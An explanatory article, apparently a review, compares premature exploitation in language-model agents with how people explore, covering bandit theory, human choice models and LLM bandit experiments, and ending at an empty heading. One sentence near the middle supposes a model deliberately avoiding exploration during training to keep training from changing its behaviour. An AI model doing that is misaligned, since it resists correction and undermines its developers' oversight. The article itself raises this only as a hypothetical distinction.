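# Premature exploitation in language model agents, compared with how people explore

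## Exploring, exploiting and settling too early

Anyone who chooses repeatedly among options of uncertain value faces a trade-off between exploitation and exploration. Exploitation is taking the option that looks best so far, which earns a reward now. Exploration is trying something else, which may earn less now but yields information that improves later choices. Premature exploitation is the mistake of settling on one option while others are still worth trying.

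The trade-off between exploring and exploiting entered statistics through medical trials, where doctors want both to learn which treatment works and to treat their current patients well. Psychologists later built laboratory games around it. In recent years, researchers have given the same games to large language models and to agents that use these models to carry out tasks over many steps. An agent may settle on one interpretation of a question or stay on one branch of a search. To judge whether it settled too early, and whether people would have done better, we need a definition of "too early" that does not depend on how the episode ended.

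### Agents built on language models

A language model turns one text, the prompt, into another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function f(p) → a that keeps nothing between calls. The model's parameters, the numbers set in training, stay the same, so the new prompt must include anything from earlier calls that the model should take into account. The text available to the model in a call is its context, which has a maximum length.

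Engineers turn a model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a search query or a command, and software called the harness carries it out, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, counts everything in an agent except the model as harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call and when execution may stop. Any of these can make an agent look more or less exploratory. If the harness trims old results from the context, the model has no record of what it has already tried. If the harness ends every run after ten actions, the agent has less to gain from exploring. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says in its testing guide *Demystifying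 evals for AI agents* that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Evidence that an agent explored too little therefore doesn't by itself show that the model was the cause.

A language model agent can learn in two ways. Training changes the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, a program lets the model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts and adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Learning in context leaves the parameters unchanged. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) describes a model working from a description and data that are entirely in the prompt. An agent that tries a door, reads that it is locked and goes to the window has learned in context. It loses the lesson when the run ends and the context is gone, unless the harness has saved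 a note. A training procedure can also stop trying varied behaviour too soon, but comparisons with people mostly concern exploration within a single context, because a model and a person can play the same game there.

### The bandit task

The simplest such game is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler chooses among several machines that look identical but pay differently. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes the basic version. The player has K options, called arms, and T rounds, where T is called the horizon. In each round the player picks one arm and receives a reward drawn from that arm's distribution, which the player does not know. The player learns nothing about the other arms in that round.

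In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each prompt summarizes the past choices and rewards, and the language model replies with its next choice. A hundred rounds of the game therefore take a hundred separate calls, and the model retains nothing from one call to the next.

Total reward depends on how generous the machines are, so researchers usually report regret, which *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) explains as the amount lost by not playing the best arm at each step. With μ* for the mean reward of the best arm and μ(aₜ) for the mean reward of the arm that the player picks in round t,

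R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

If the best arm has an average reward of 0.6 and the other has 0.4, a player who spends 30 of 100 rounds on the worse arm has a regret of 6. Theorists care most about how regret grows with T. If it grows linearly, the player keeps losing at a constant rate, whereas slower growth means that the loss per round shrinks towards zero. A player who has to learn which arm is best cannot guarantee zero regret, because the textbook proves that for every algorithm there is some bandit problem on which its expected regret is at least of the order of √(KT).

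Four rules for choosing arms recur in the work on language models, and an unlucky start shows how they differ. Suppose a good arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, a bad arm does so with probability 0.4, and both otherwise give 0. The player tries each arm once, and the good arm gives 0 while the bad arm gives 1. This has a 16% chance of happening (0.4 × 0.4).

The *greedy rule* always takes the arm with the highest average reward so far. Here that is the bad arm, whose average is 1. That average will fall, but it can never reach zero because it already includes a success. The good arm's average is zero, so the greedy player never tries it again and loses 0.2 per round on average for the rest of the game. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) explains that greedy choice generally has linear regret because the best arm can look poor after one pull and never be pulled again.

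Under the *ε-greedy rule* the player makes the greedy choice most of the time but, with a small probability ε, picks an arm at random. With ε = 0.1, the player in the example returns to the good arm with a probability of 0.05 in each round, which eventually corrects the mistake. But the random picks never stop. Even after a thousand rounds, one round in twenty still goes to the bad arm, so regret again grows linearly, as *Online Learning* (2018), a survey, points out. Shrinking ε over time solves this problem. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a schedule in which ε falls in proportion to 1/t and regret grows only with the logarithm of time. This schedule has a demanding condition, which is that the player must know in advance a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the second-best.

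The random picks in ε-greedy also ignore how often each arm has been tried, so an arm with one try gets no more of them than an arm with a thousand. *Upper confidence bound* (UCB) rules correct this. For each arm, the player takes the average reward so far, adds a margin that is larger when the arm has had fewer tries, and picks the arm with the highest sum. In the version called UCB1, the margin is √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of times the arm has been tried. According to the textbook, an arm can have the highest sum because its average is high or because the player knows little about it, and either is a good reason to choose it. After the unlucky start, with T = 100, both margins are about 3.03, so the player first takes the bad arm again. The bad arm's margin falls to 2.15 after its second try and 1.75 after its third, while the good arm's margin stays the same. Even if the bad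 arm pays out every time, its sum after three tries is only 2.75, so the player goes back to the good arm. The regret of UCB1 is at most of the order of √(KT ln T), which is close to the theoretical minimum.

*Thompson sampling* comes from a 1933 article by Thompson, which *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* describes as the first on the bandit problem. The player keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean reward, draws one value from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. An arm that has been tried only a few times has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes high. If the player starts by treating every payoff probability as equally likely, then after the unlucky start the player picks the good arm next with probability 1/6. As results come in, the distributions narrow and the player explores less, without a preset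 schedule.

### When settling is right

Noise makes it hard to see whether any one choice was a mistake, so this example has none. Option A always gives a reward of 0.5, and the player knows this. Option B either always gives 0.8 or always gives 0, with equal probability, and a single try reveals which.

The expected payoff of B is 0.4, less than that of A, so a player who looks only one round ahead never tries it. A player could instead try B once and then keep whichever option is better. The first round yields 0.4 on average. Each later round yields 0.8 in half of the cases and 0.5 in the other half, an average of 0.65. Over T rounds, this plan yields an average total of 0.4 + 0.65(T − 1), compared with 0.5T for staying with A.

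| Rounds (T) | Staying with A | Trying B once, then keeping the better | Chance of a good B above which trying it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 45.5% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 25% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.25 | 14.3% |
| 100 | 50 | 64.75 | 1.6% |

With one round to play, staying with A is right. With two or more, trying B is better, and its advantage, 0.15T − 0.25, grows with the length of the game. The formula also holds mid-game if T is the number of rounds left, so each round of delay in trying B reduces that advantage by 0.15.

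The last column of the table does not assume equal odds. If B is the good kind with probability p, trying it beats staying with A whenever p is greater than 5/(5 + 3T). That threshold is one in seven over ten rounds and one in 61 over a hundred, so with a hundred rounds even a very pessimistic player should try B. Whether committing early is a mistake therefore depends on the horizon and on the prior, meaning the odds the player has reason to assign before trying anything.

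A choice should be judged by its expected regret rather than by how one game turns out. Suppose there are ten rounds and B is the worthless kind. A player who never tried B ends with zero regret, while a player who tried it once ends with a regret of 0.5. Staying with A was still the mistake, because its expected regret, averaged over both kinds of B, is 1.5, compared with 0.25 for trying B. Even the best available plan has some regret, so regret above zero doesn't prove that a player explored badly.

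### What counts as premature exploitation

An agent exploits prematurely when it settles on an option or plan even though trying others would have a higher expected value, given the steps it has left. When an agent is working on a task, an option may be a file to inspect or a hypothesis about a fault, and the steps it has left are the actions or queries remaining in its interaction budget.

The expectation should be calculated from the odds that the task description and the results so far support. If nobody has told the agent how likely B is to be good, it might act as though the chance were 5%. Staying with A for ten rounds is then correct given that assumption, since 5% is below the 14.3% in the table, but the assumption itself is doubtful. An agent that has the odds right but gives no weight to gaining information would make exactly the same choices, so someone who sees only the choices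 cannot tell the two agents apart.

*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses "premature exploitation" more narrowly, to mean acting on prior knowledge from training before learning enough about the current environment. Its agents work in text simulations of a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. The failures it describes include confidently following a plan for surroundings the agent has not examined and misjudging the arguments a particular tool takes.

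The two definitions can disagree in both directions. The greedy player who abandons the good arm after one bad draw acts on too little evidence from the game, not on prior knowledge. This is premature exploitation in the wide sense but not in the sense of Ye and colleagues. Conversely, an agent with one step left, or with accurate prior knowledge, does well to act on what it has, but the narrow definition may still count this as premature, depending on how much information one calls enough. The narrow definition is useful in practice because it identifies a cause, which suggests a remedy (look around first) that Ye and colleagues went on to measure and train. As a general definition, however, it leaves out lock-in after feedback, which bandit tasks are good at exposing.

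### Behaviour that looks similar

Some sound algorithms settle early by design, so settling early is not a fault in itself. The textbook's explore-first rule tries each arm a fixed number of times, then plays the best-performing arm for all remaining rounds, regardless of later rewards. If the number of tries is well chosen for the total number of rounds, T, regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), which is slower than linear. A better rule, successive elimination, permanently drops an arm as soon as its upper confidence bound falls below another arm's lower confidence bound.

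In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) use "premature commitment" only for early settling that prevents useful revision, and their experiment shows how hard this is to distinguish from harmless early settling. They ran an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for evidence. At the fourth step, they measured how similar the model's internal states were across the ten runs. Greater similarity went with more uniform behaviour over the whole run but not with correctness, so agreement between runs can show that an agent has settled, but not whether it should have. Mean similarity was 0.90 for the 62 questions that the agent mostly answered correctly and 0.93 for the 21 on which it mostly repeated the same wrong answer, a difference that chance could easily produce.

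Exploiting too little can reduce reward as much as exploiting too early. Krishnamurthy and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model fails at a bandit task. Either it never picks the best arm again after some round, or it keeps picking all arms about equally often. Only the first is premature exploitation. A player who has discovered that B yields 0.8 but still chooses by coin toss in every round averages 0.65 per round because it doesn't exploit what it has learned. Since both faults raise regret, high regret alone does not show which one occurred. Frequent switching is also ambiguous, because an agent can switch often without favouring the option it knows least about. Psychologists therefore fit choice models with separate parameters for noise and for the effect of uncertainty on choice.

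Long runs of the same choice can also have several causes. The model that Zhang and colleagues fit to the choices of people and language models includes a term for repeating the previous choice regardless of its reward. A player with a strong habit of repeating sticks to a poor option as readily as to a good one, and sticking to an option one knows to be worse is not exploitation. If habit keeps an agent from trying a worthwhile alternative, the definition of premature exploitation still applies, because it concerns the choice and not its cause, but correcting the agent's estimates would not help. Good strategies also repeat choices. When Zhang and colleagues fitted their model to simulated choices from UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy, they found a tendency to repeat in all three, because the leading option stays in the lead until new results displace it.

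Premature exploitation is clearest when an agent submits its best answer so far even though it has budget left and further search would be worthwhile. An agent that declares the task impossible has given up, and calling that exploitation is a stretch because it hasn't chosen anything to exploit. Ye and colleagues observed some agents that ended a free exploration phase early and others that fell into loops. A looping agent uses up its steps without exploring anything, so the number of steps is a poor measure of exploration. When a run ends early, it is also worth checking whether the harness stopped it.

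Low variety in generated text is only indirectly related to premature exploitation, in that an agent never tries an alternative it does not list. A model that offers ten similar plots for a story receives no payoffs to learn from, so it faces no trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Variety between runs is also different from exploration within a run. UCB1 explores well with no randomness except in breaking ties, and two runs with the same rewards are identical. Krishnamurthy and colleagues relied on this distinction when they set the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero in many of their tests. Any exploration then had to come from the model's choice of action rather than from chance.

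Finally, a model might deliberately avoid exploring during training to keep training from changing its behaviour. That would be a strategy, not a misjudgement of what the untried options are worth.

### Three standards, three verdicts

In the example of A and B, we can calculate when settling is too early because we know the odds and the horizon, but few real tasks provide both. Researchers therefore compare an agent with an optimal rule, a simple algorithm or people. They call it under-exploration when the agent tries alternatives less than that standard does, so the term means little unless the standard is named.

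An optimal rule earns the highest average reward possible for a given prior and horizon. It is the only one of the three standards that corresponds directly to the definition of premature exploitation. For most agent tasks, nobody can write this rule down. In debugging, for example, there is no agreed prior over where the fault might be. The optimal rule also depends on the scoring. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent on the best solution it finds within its interaction budget and ignores what it collects along the way, so a bad try only uses up a step. If the player in the example has already seen A's 0.5 and only the best result counts, trying B is right even with a single round left, because another 0.5 adds nothing. An agent that explores the right amount for maximising total reward could therefore appear to explore too little under this scoring.

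When the optimum is unknown, researchers can compare an agent with simple algorithms instead. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used UCB and Thompson sampling for this, and JafariRaviz and colleagues wrote search rules of a few lines each. A 2025 study of human choices by Ding and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues discuss, defines both over- and under-exploration by comparison with Thompson sampling. An agent that does worse than a few lines of code clearly could have done better. But an algorithm can also explore too much for a given problem. If UCB1 plays ten rounds of the example when B is the worthless kind, it tries B three times, although one try would be enough, because its formula allows for noise that isn't there.

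Suppose an agent plays those ten rounds once. It tries B in the first round, gets nothing, and plays A in the other nine. This is perfect play under the optimal rule, but the agent under-explores by the standard of UCB1, which tries B three times. Suppose also that most people, given the same instructions, would take the sure 0.5 every round and never try B. That result is hypothetical but not absurd, and it would mean the agent explores too much by the human standard. All three comparisons are sound, but they measure different things.

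Comparing agents with people helps show what changes when an agent takes over a person's work. People need not explore well for the comparison to be useful, although sometimes they do. Zhang and colleagues used a task with four arms whose payoffs drift over time, so the standard guarantees for UCB and Thompson sampling no longer hold. People had lower regret on this task than both the language models and the algorithms, so an agent could have matched UCB and still done worse than people. How far this result generalizes depends on who the people were and what they were playing for. They were 31 participants in a laboratory experiment, who each played 300 rounds for a fixed payment and a performance bonus.

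## How people explore

In ordinary bandit games, it is hard to tell whether a player who leaves the most rewarding option for another wants to learn something or has just made a mistake. Players choose good options more often than bad ones, so after a few rounds the options they know least about are mostly the ones that have given the lowest rewards. Players who want to learn then have reason to choose different options from those who want points, which makes both motives hard to measure from choices alone.

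### The Horizon task

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*, separated directed from random exploration by making the first few choices for the player. In the experiment, which Geana (2015) describes in detail in *Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration*, 31 Princeton students each played 320 short games for course credit. Each game had two slot machines that paid between 1 and 100 points. Each machine's payoffs varied around a fixed mean with a standard deviation of 8, and the two means differed by 4 to 30 points.

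For the first four rounds, a green square marked the machine the player had to use. In some games the player had to try each machine twice, and in others one machine once and the other three times. The player then chose freely, either once or six times, and could see from the start how many choices there would be. All earlier payoffs stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them. Because the experimenters fixed the first four plays, how much a player knew about a machine did not depend on how well it paid.

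The games with one free choice serve as a baseline, because information has no use in a last round. Players may still like or dislike the less familiar machine for its own sake, and everyone makes mistakes. As *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* points out, comparing the long games with the short ones removes these personal tendencies and leaves the exploration people do because it might help them in later choices. The comparison uses only the first free choice, because after that the player's own decisions make reward and information hard to separate again.

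Geana gives the model that the team fitted to this choice. The probability of choosing machine a over machine b is

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp{−[(Rₐ − R_b) + α(Iₐ − I_b) + B(sₐ − s_b)] / σ}).

R is a machine's average payoff so far. The difference Iₐ − I_b is 1 if the player has seen less of machine a than of machine b, −1 if the player has seen more of it, and 0 if the player has seen both equally. The s terms allow for a preference for the left or right side. The parameter α is an uncertainty bonus in points, and σ is the amount of noise in the choice.

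The bonus for the less familiar machine was larger in the long games for 25 of 30 people, and the noise in their choices was larger for 28. With six choices ahead, players still picked the less familiar machine half the time when it had averaged 8 points less. People therefore used both directed exploration, which shifts the payoff difference at which they choose each machine equally often, and random exploration, which makes their choices depend less on that difference.

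On this choice, people tended to explore more than was optimal. Geana ran the same fitting procedure on simulated choices from the optimal rule and found that people's bonus was larger than the rule's. The optimal rule also has no noise.

The rise in noise may instead reflect carelessness, because a slip on the first of six choices matters less to the total than a slip on the only one. Noise also fell over the course of the long games, which fits either explanation. In addition, a fitted model treats whatever it fails to predict as noise, and some of that may follow rules that the model leaves out. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* examines this distinction between random and rule-based noise. Better evidence that directed and random exploration are separate comes from *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, which reports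 that magnetic stimulation of that region at the front of the brain affected directed exploration but not random exploration.

### A model for longer games

For games in which players choose freely throughout, psychologists usually combine a learning rule with a choice rule. The version that Zhang and colleagues use assumes that a player holds two numbers for each option: Q, the estimated mean payoff, and S, the standard deviation of that estimate. When the chosen option pays r, a calculation called a Kalman filter updates both:

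κ = S² / (S² + σ₀²)

Q ← Q + κ(r − Q)

S² ← (1 − κ)S²

σ₀² is the variance of single payoffs around their mean, and κ is the share of the surprise that the player adds to Q. Suppose Q starts at 0 and S at 10, with σ₀² equal to 10. If the first payoff is 11, κ is 0.91, so Q rises to 10 and S falls to 3. At the next payoff, κ is only 0.48. An option the player has not tried keeps its Q of 0 and S of 10.

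If payoffs drift over time, every Q also moves slightly towards the long-run average payoff after each round, and every S² shrinks by a small proportion and then grows by the variance of the drift. An option the player neglects therefore becomes steadily more uncertain and more worth checking.

The choice rule is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities:

P(k) = exp{β[Q_k + φS_k + ρL_k]} / Σᵢ exp{β[Qᵢ + φSᵢ + ρLᵢ]}

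L is 1 for the option chosen in the previous round and 0 for the others. The inverse temperature β sets how strictly choices follow the scores, φ is the uncertainty bonus, and ρ is the bonus for repeating the last choice.

Suppose option A has an estimated mean of 60 and an uncertainty of 2, while option B has an estimated mean of 55 and an uncertainty of 10. The player chose A last time.

| β | φ | ρ | Chance of choosing B |
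|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 40% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | under 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 95% |

In the first row, the player chooses B 27% of the time purely because of noise, and would do so just as often if they knew B's mean perfectly. With φ at 1, B's score rises to 65 against 62 for A, so the player is more likely to choose B. The player in the fourth row nearly follows the greedy rule and would try B about once in 150 rounds. The last row has as little noise as the fourth but a lot of exploration, much like UCB1.

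The parameters summarize people's choices, but people may not do the arithmetic in their heads. The parameters also depend on what else is in the formula, as the third row suggests.

### Noise that shrinks as players learn

The softmax rule keeps β the same in every round, whereas under Thompson sampling choices become less random as the player learns. If the player's belief about each of two options is a normal distribution with mean Q and standard deviation S, the difference between the two draws has mean V = Q₁ − Q₂ and standard deviation TU = √(S₁² + S₂²), the total uncertainty. The player chooses option 1 with probability Φ(V/TU), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

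In 2018 the psychologist Samuel Gershman combined this with an uncertainty bonus in a single formula, known as a probit model:

P(1) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

The relative uncertainty is RU = S₁ − S₂. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* notes that the formula reduces to an upper-confidence-bound rule when w₃ is zero, to Thompson sampling when w₂ is zero, and to noise of a constant size when both weights are zero.

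Gershman's data came from 45 people recruited online, who each played 20 two-armed games of ten rounds for a fixed $1.50. Zhang and colleagues refitted the probit model to these data and got average weights of 0.03 for w₁, 0.14 for w₂ and 0.88 for w₃. The weights w₂ and w₃ are clearly positive, but w₁ is indistinguishable from zero.

With these weights, people would choose the uncertain option B from the table about 71% of the time, mostly because of relative uncertainty. If both options had an uncertainty of 10, people would choose the one that looked 5 points worse 33% of the time, but if both had an uncertainty of 2, they would choose it only 5% of the time. They would choose erratically while they knew little and pick the better-looking option quite consistently once they knew more, which is roughly what a good algorithm does.

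Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras (2018), in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, tested the two effects by changing uncertainty directly. Their 116 participants, aged 15 to 90, saw a label on each machine: "safe" if it always paid the same amount, "risky" if its payoffs varied. Giving one machine each label moved the point of indifference without detectably changing how steeply choices followed value. Making both machines risky flattened the curve without detectably moving the indifference point. A model with both uncertainty terms also fitted better than a model with value and relative uncertainty alone. (These authors keep the words "random exploration" for noise that grows with total uncertainty; most of the work on language models measures the plainer kind, through β.)

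### Why the bonus went missing in 2006

An earlier, influential experiment found no uncertainty bonus. In *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006) had 14 people play four slot machines inside a brain scanner for points they could exchange for money. Each machine's mean payoff drifted from round to round, so players could learn its current value only by playing it.

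Eleven of the 14 participants said afterwards that they had sometimes tried slot machines to find out which paid best. The team compared three models of their choices, all built on a Kalman filter: an ε-greedy rule, a softmax, and a softmax with an uncertainty bonus. The softmax fit clearly better than ε-greedy, so when people departed from the best-looking machine, they still favoured machines with higher estimated values. But the best-fitting uncertainty bonus was negligible, so, despite these reports, people did not seem to choose machines in order to learn about them. By the model's estimates, about 36% of choices went to a machine other than the best-looking one. The team classed all of these as exploration, though this would also include slips and habit.

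In *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, Chakroun, Mathar and colleagues (2020) had 31 men play the drifting bandit. Zhang and colleagues later compared the same men with language models. Each man played on three separate days, once after L-dopa, which boosts the brain chemical dopamine, once after haloperidol, which blocks some dopamine receptors, and once after a placebo. The researchers compared eight models of the men's choices. The model that predicted best under every drug combined the Kalman filter with random exploration, an uncertainty bonus and a bonus for repeating the last choice, which earlier models had left out.

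Leaving the habit term out of a model can hide directed exploration. The machine a person has just played is usually one they know relatively well, so a habit of repeating choices looks like a dislike of uncertainty. In the third row of the table, the player has a φ of 1 and a habit worth 5 points. A researcher who fitted that 40% without a habit term would conclude that φ was about 0.4. The same happens with real data. Zhang and colleagues refitted Chakroun's placebo sessions and got an average φ of 0.16 without the habit term and 0.88 with it, while β stayed at 0.17. On Gershman's stationary task, where the habit was much weaker, the average φ was 0.87 without the term and 1.08 with it.

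This is the most likely reason for the null result of 2006, though a small sample and averaging across people may also have contributed. The average can be near zero even when hardly anyone is indifferent to uncertainty. In the fit without a habit term, φ has a mean of 0.16 but a standard deviation across people of 0.77, which would put about four in ten people below zero.

Chakroun and colleagues also found that L-dopa lowered directed exploration, both in the fitted φ and in the share of choices that went to the most uncertain machine, but had no detectable effect on the players' earnings. This makes it harder to infer performance from the parameters.

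### Searching among too many options to try

People can easily try all four machines. In *Generalization guides human exploration in vast decision spaces* (2018), Wu, Schulz and colleagues studied how people choose when there are too many options to try. In one version, people had only 20 or 40 clicks on a grid of 121 tiles with hidden payoffs. Nearby tiles had similar payoffs, so people could also learn about the tiles around the one they clicked.

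The model that predicted people's choices best replaces the separate estimates of a Kalman filter with a Gaussian process, which uses each observation to update the estimates for nearby tiles too. In a common version, the correlation between two tiles at distance d is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how far the player generalises. If ℓ = 1 and a tile gives 20 points above average, then, ignoring noise in the rewards, the player should expect the tile next to it to give about 12 above average and should be about 20% less uncertain about it than before. The player's estimate for a tile three away should barely change.

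The rest of the model in *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps* adds each option's expected reward to its weighted uncertainty, then uses a softmax to turn the sums into a choice. The uncertainty term is directed exploration again, but here it works on a map of the options. A person who leaves a hundred tiles untouched may have good reason to ignore most of them, and counting untried options would make that person look far less exploratory than they were. Wu and colleagues also found that people generalised over shorter distances than the payoffs warranted, although this sometimes helped them.

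### Where people settle too early

People do stop exploring too soon in other settings, although the experiments so far might suggest that this is rare. The best-known reason is that someone who avoids an option stops learning about it, which is also what trapped the greedy player after an unlucky start.

Suppose meals at a familiar café are worth 0, and meals at a new one are worth +3 or −1 with equal probability, so the new café is better by 1 on average. A diner keeps going to the new café unless its average so far falls below zero. Half of diners get a bad first meal and never return. Others leave after later bad meals, and in the long run about 54% abandon the better café. Diners who overrate a café, by contrast, keep eating there and so correct their mistake.

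Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid once will afterwards avoid cold ones too. They showed that it biases learners against new or risky options. Again, whether leaving a café after one bad meal is premature depends on how many dinners remain and how common good cafés are.

False beliefs about categories can persist in the same way. Suppose that mushrooms are poisonous only if they have both spots and a red cap, and that the four combinations are equally common. Someone who concludes that spots alone mean poison will avoid half of the mushrooms, though only a quarter are harmful. Since that person never eats another spotted mushroom, they never learn that the ones without red caps are safe. Rich and Gureckis (2018), who call such cases learning traps, found that people readily fell into one with this structure,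 even when the experimenters changed the task in ways that should have helped.

People also stop early when exploring further would only take time. Hertwig and colleagues (2004) let participants draw as many times as they liked from two sources of payoffs before making a single choice that counted, and the typical participant drew a total of about 15 times. At seven draws per source, a payoff that comes up one time in ten has a 48% chance of never appearing. A sample this small is often enough to find the better source, and skipping another fifty draws saves time, but rare events will have little influence on the decision.

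The forced rounds probably explain part of why people show too large an uncertainty bonus in the Horizon task but get stuck here. Every player in the Horizon task has seen both machines pay before making any decision, and the screen shows which one has fewer results. Players can't reject a machine after one bad result and then forget about it. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* describes many cases in which people avoid uncertainty as well as cases in which they seek it, so a finding from either kind of task is weak evidence about the other.

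### Children, adults and individuals

Children seem less prone than adults to learning traps. In a task designed to create such a trap, children explored more than adults and learned the true structure better, even though exploring could lose them points (Liquin and Gopnik, 2022). An adult who avoided those losses could score well while holding a false belief. Which group explored better therefore depends on whether we measure points or knowledge, and knowledge may be worth more to a learner with many years ahead.

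How people explore also changes with age. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* examines two shortcuts that need no estimate of uncertainty: choosing at random regardless of value and choosing whatever is new. As its title indicates, young people rely on such shortcuts less as they grow up. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* reports less random exploration among older adults on the Horizon task.

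Adults of the same age also differ considerably. In the fit with a habit term, the uncertainty bonus φ on the drifting bandit has a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.85 across people. If those values follow a normal distribution, about 15% of people have a negative bonus and avoid uncertain machines. Some of this variation is related to how people value future rewards. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports that people who discounted later rewards more heavily showed less directed exploration, as one would expect if they cared less about using the information.

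Links between exploration and mental health are less settled. Fan, Gershman and Phelps, in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, studied 985 people and found less directed exploration among those prone to the physical symptoms of anxiety. But *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* covers three common bandit tasks and reports no link between exploration and psychiatric assessments. The medical evidence on dopamine is more consistent. *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration* agrees with Chakroun's finding that extra dopamine reduces directed exploration.

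### What human-level exploration can mean

There is no single human value of φ for an agent to match. It was 0.88 on the drifting bandit and 1.08 on Gershman's task. In the Horizon task, the standard error is 8 points for one payoff and 4.6 for the average of three, so a bonus of 8 points corresponds to a φ of about 2.4 if players start with no idea of the means. These figures come from different people and different games, and one extra term in the formula can multiply the estimate by five, as it did on the drifting bandit. β is even harder to transfer between games because it depends on the unit of reward. If every payoff in a game doubled and people chose exactly as before, the fitted β would halve.

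An agent can match people's results without exploring as they do. In Gershman's game the two arms differ by 11.3 points on average, so a player who tries each arm once has already lost that much on average. People's regret over all ten rounds was also 11.3. Since they made some mistakes later, they can hardly have tried both arms in every game. Skipping the second arm is sensible when the first pays 20 and a typical arm pays nothing. People did better than the UCB rule that Zhang and colleagues ran, partly by exploring less. That rule always tried both arms, and its regret was 14.7.

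A claim about human-level exploration therefore requires that the agent and the people have the same information, number of remaining steps and scoring. The agent should also be compared with the range of human behaviour as well as the average. Researchers have met several of these conditions by fitting the choice models above to language models on the same bandit tasks. Games such as Little Alchemy 2, where players must discover the rules, need separate comparisons. Even a well-matched comparison cannot establish that an agent exploits prematurely. An agent with a smaller uncertainty bonus than people have in the Horizon task might be closer to the optimum, and an agent that escapes a learning trap no more often than adults do would match them but still settle too early.

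## Language models on the same bandit tasks

A language model can play a bandit game in text, because the game needs only a record of past payoffs and a request for the next choice. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023), Binz and Schulz gave the Horizon task to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-3 had low regret but showed little directed exploration. The low regret is weak evidence of skill, because a player who always chooses the option with the higher average payoff after the forced rounds can do quite well.

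### Runs that never return to the best arm

Krishnamurthy and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play a game with no forced rounds that usually lasted 100 rounds. One of its five buttons paid off with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The prompts either listed every past result or gave each button's average. Some hinted at the need to explore, and some asked the model to reason in writing before it chose.

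The team's main measure was the *suffix failure*, a run in which the player never chooses the best button again after a certain round. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 never chose the best button in the second half of the game in five runs out of ten. The same happened in 48% of runs with the greedy rule and 2% with UCB. In a longer test of 500 rounds, more than 60% of GPT-4's 20 runs were suffix failures.

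The problem did not show in earnings over 100 rounds. On a scale where 0 means always pressing a bad button and 1 means always pressing the best one, the median GPT-4 run earned 0.63 and the median UCB run 0.55. The lucky GPT-4 runs settled on the best button almost immediately and lost nothing to exploration. The unlucky ones lost 0.2 per round for the rest of the game, so their total loss would grow in a longer game.

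With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 made the greedy choice, the button with the highest average, in only 52% of rounds, so it often got stuck on another button. Adding the averages to the prompt raised that share to 99% but gave GPT-4 no reason to try other buttons, and six runs out of ten still ended in suffix failures.

*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2026) tested exploitation separately from exploration by giving models the finished history of a five-button game and asking for the button with the highest average so far. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse as the history grew longer and the averages closer, while GPT-5-mini made no mistakes. So some of the poor results in 2024 came from a failure to exploit, which newer models have overcome in games this simple. But when the best choice depended on changing circumstances described in the prompt,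 even GPT-5.2 did worse than a linear regression.

Of the set-ups Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried, only one explored well. It combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of the averages, a repeated request to reason in writing and a sampling temperature of zero. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, it had a suffix failure rate of 3%. With the raw list in place of the summary, the rate was 12%.

Small changes in how the goal is worded can affect how well a model explores. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) compared two instructions to maximize reward. One told the model to do so by pulling the best arm, and the other "by finding out which arm has the highest probability of success". Under the first wording, models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation often committed early to a poor arm. They explored considerably better under the second, which asked for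 exploration directly, though GPT-4 still struggled when two arms differed by only 0.2.

### A matched comparison with people

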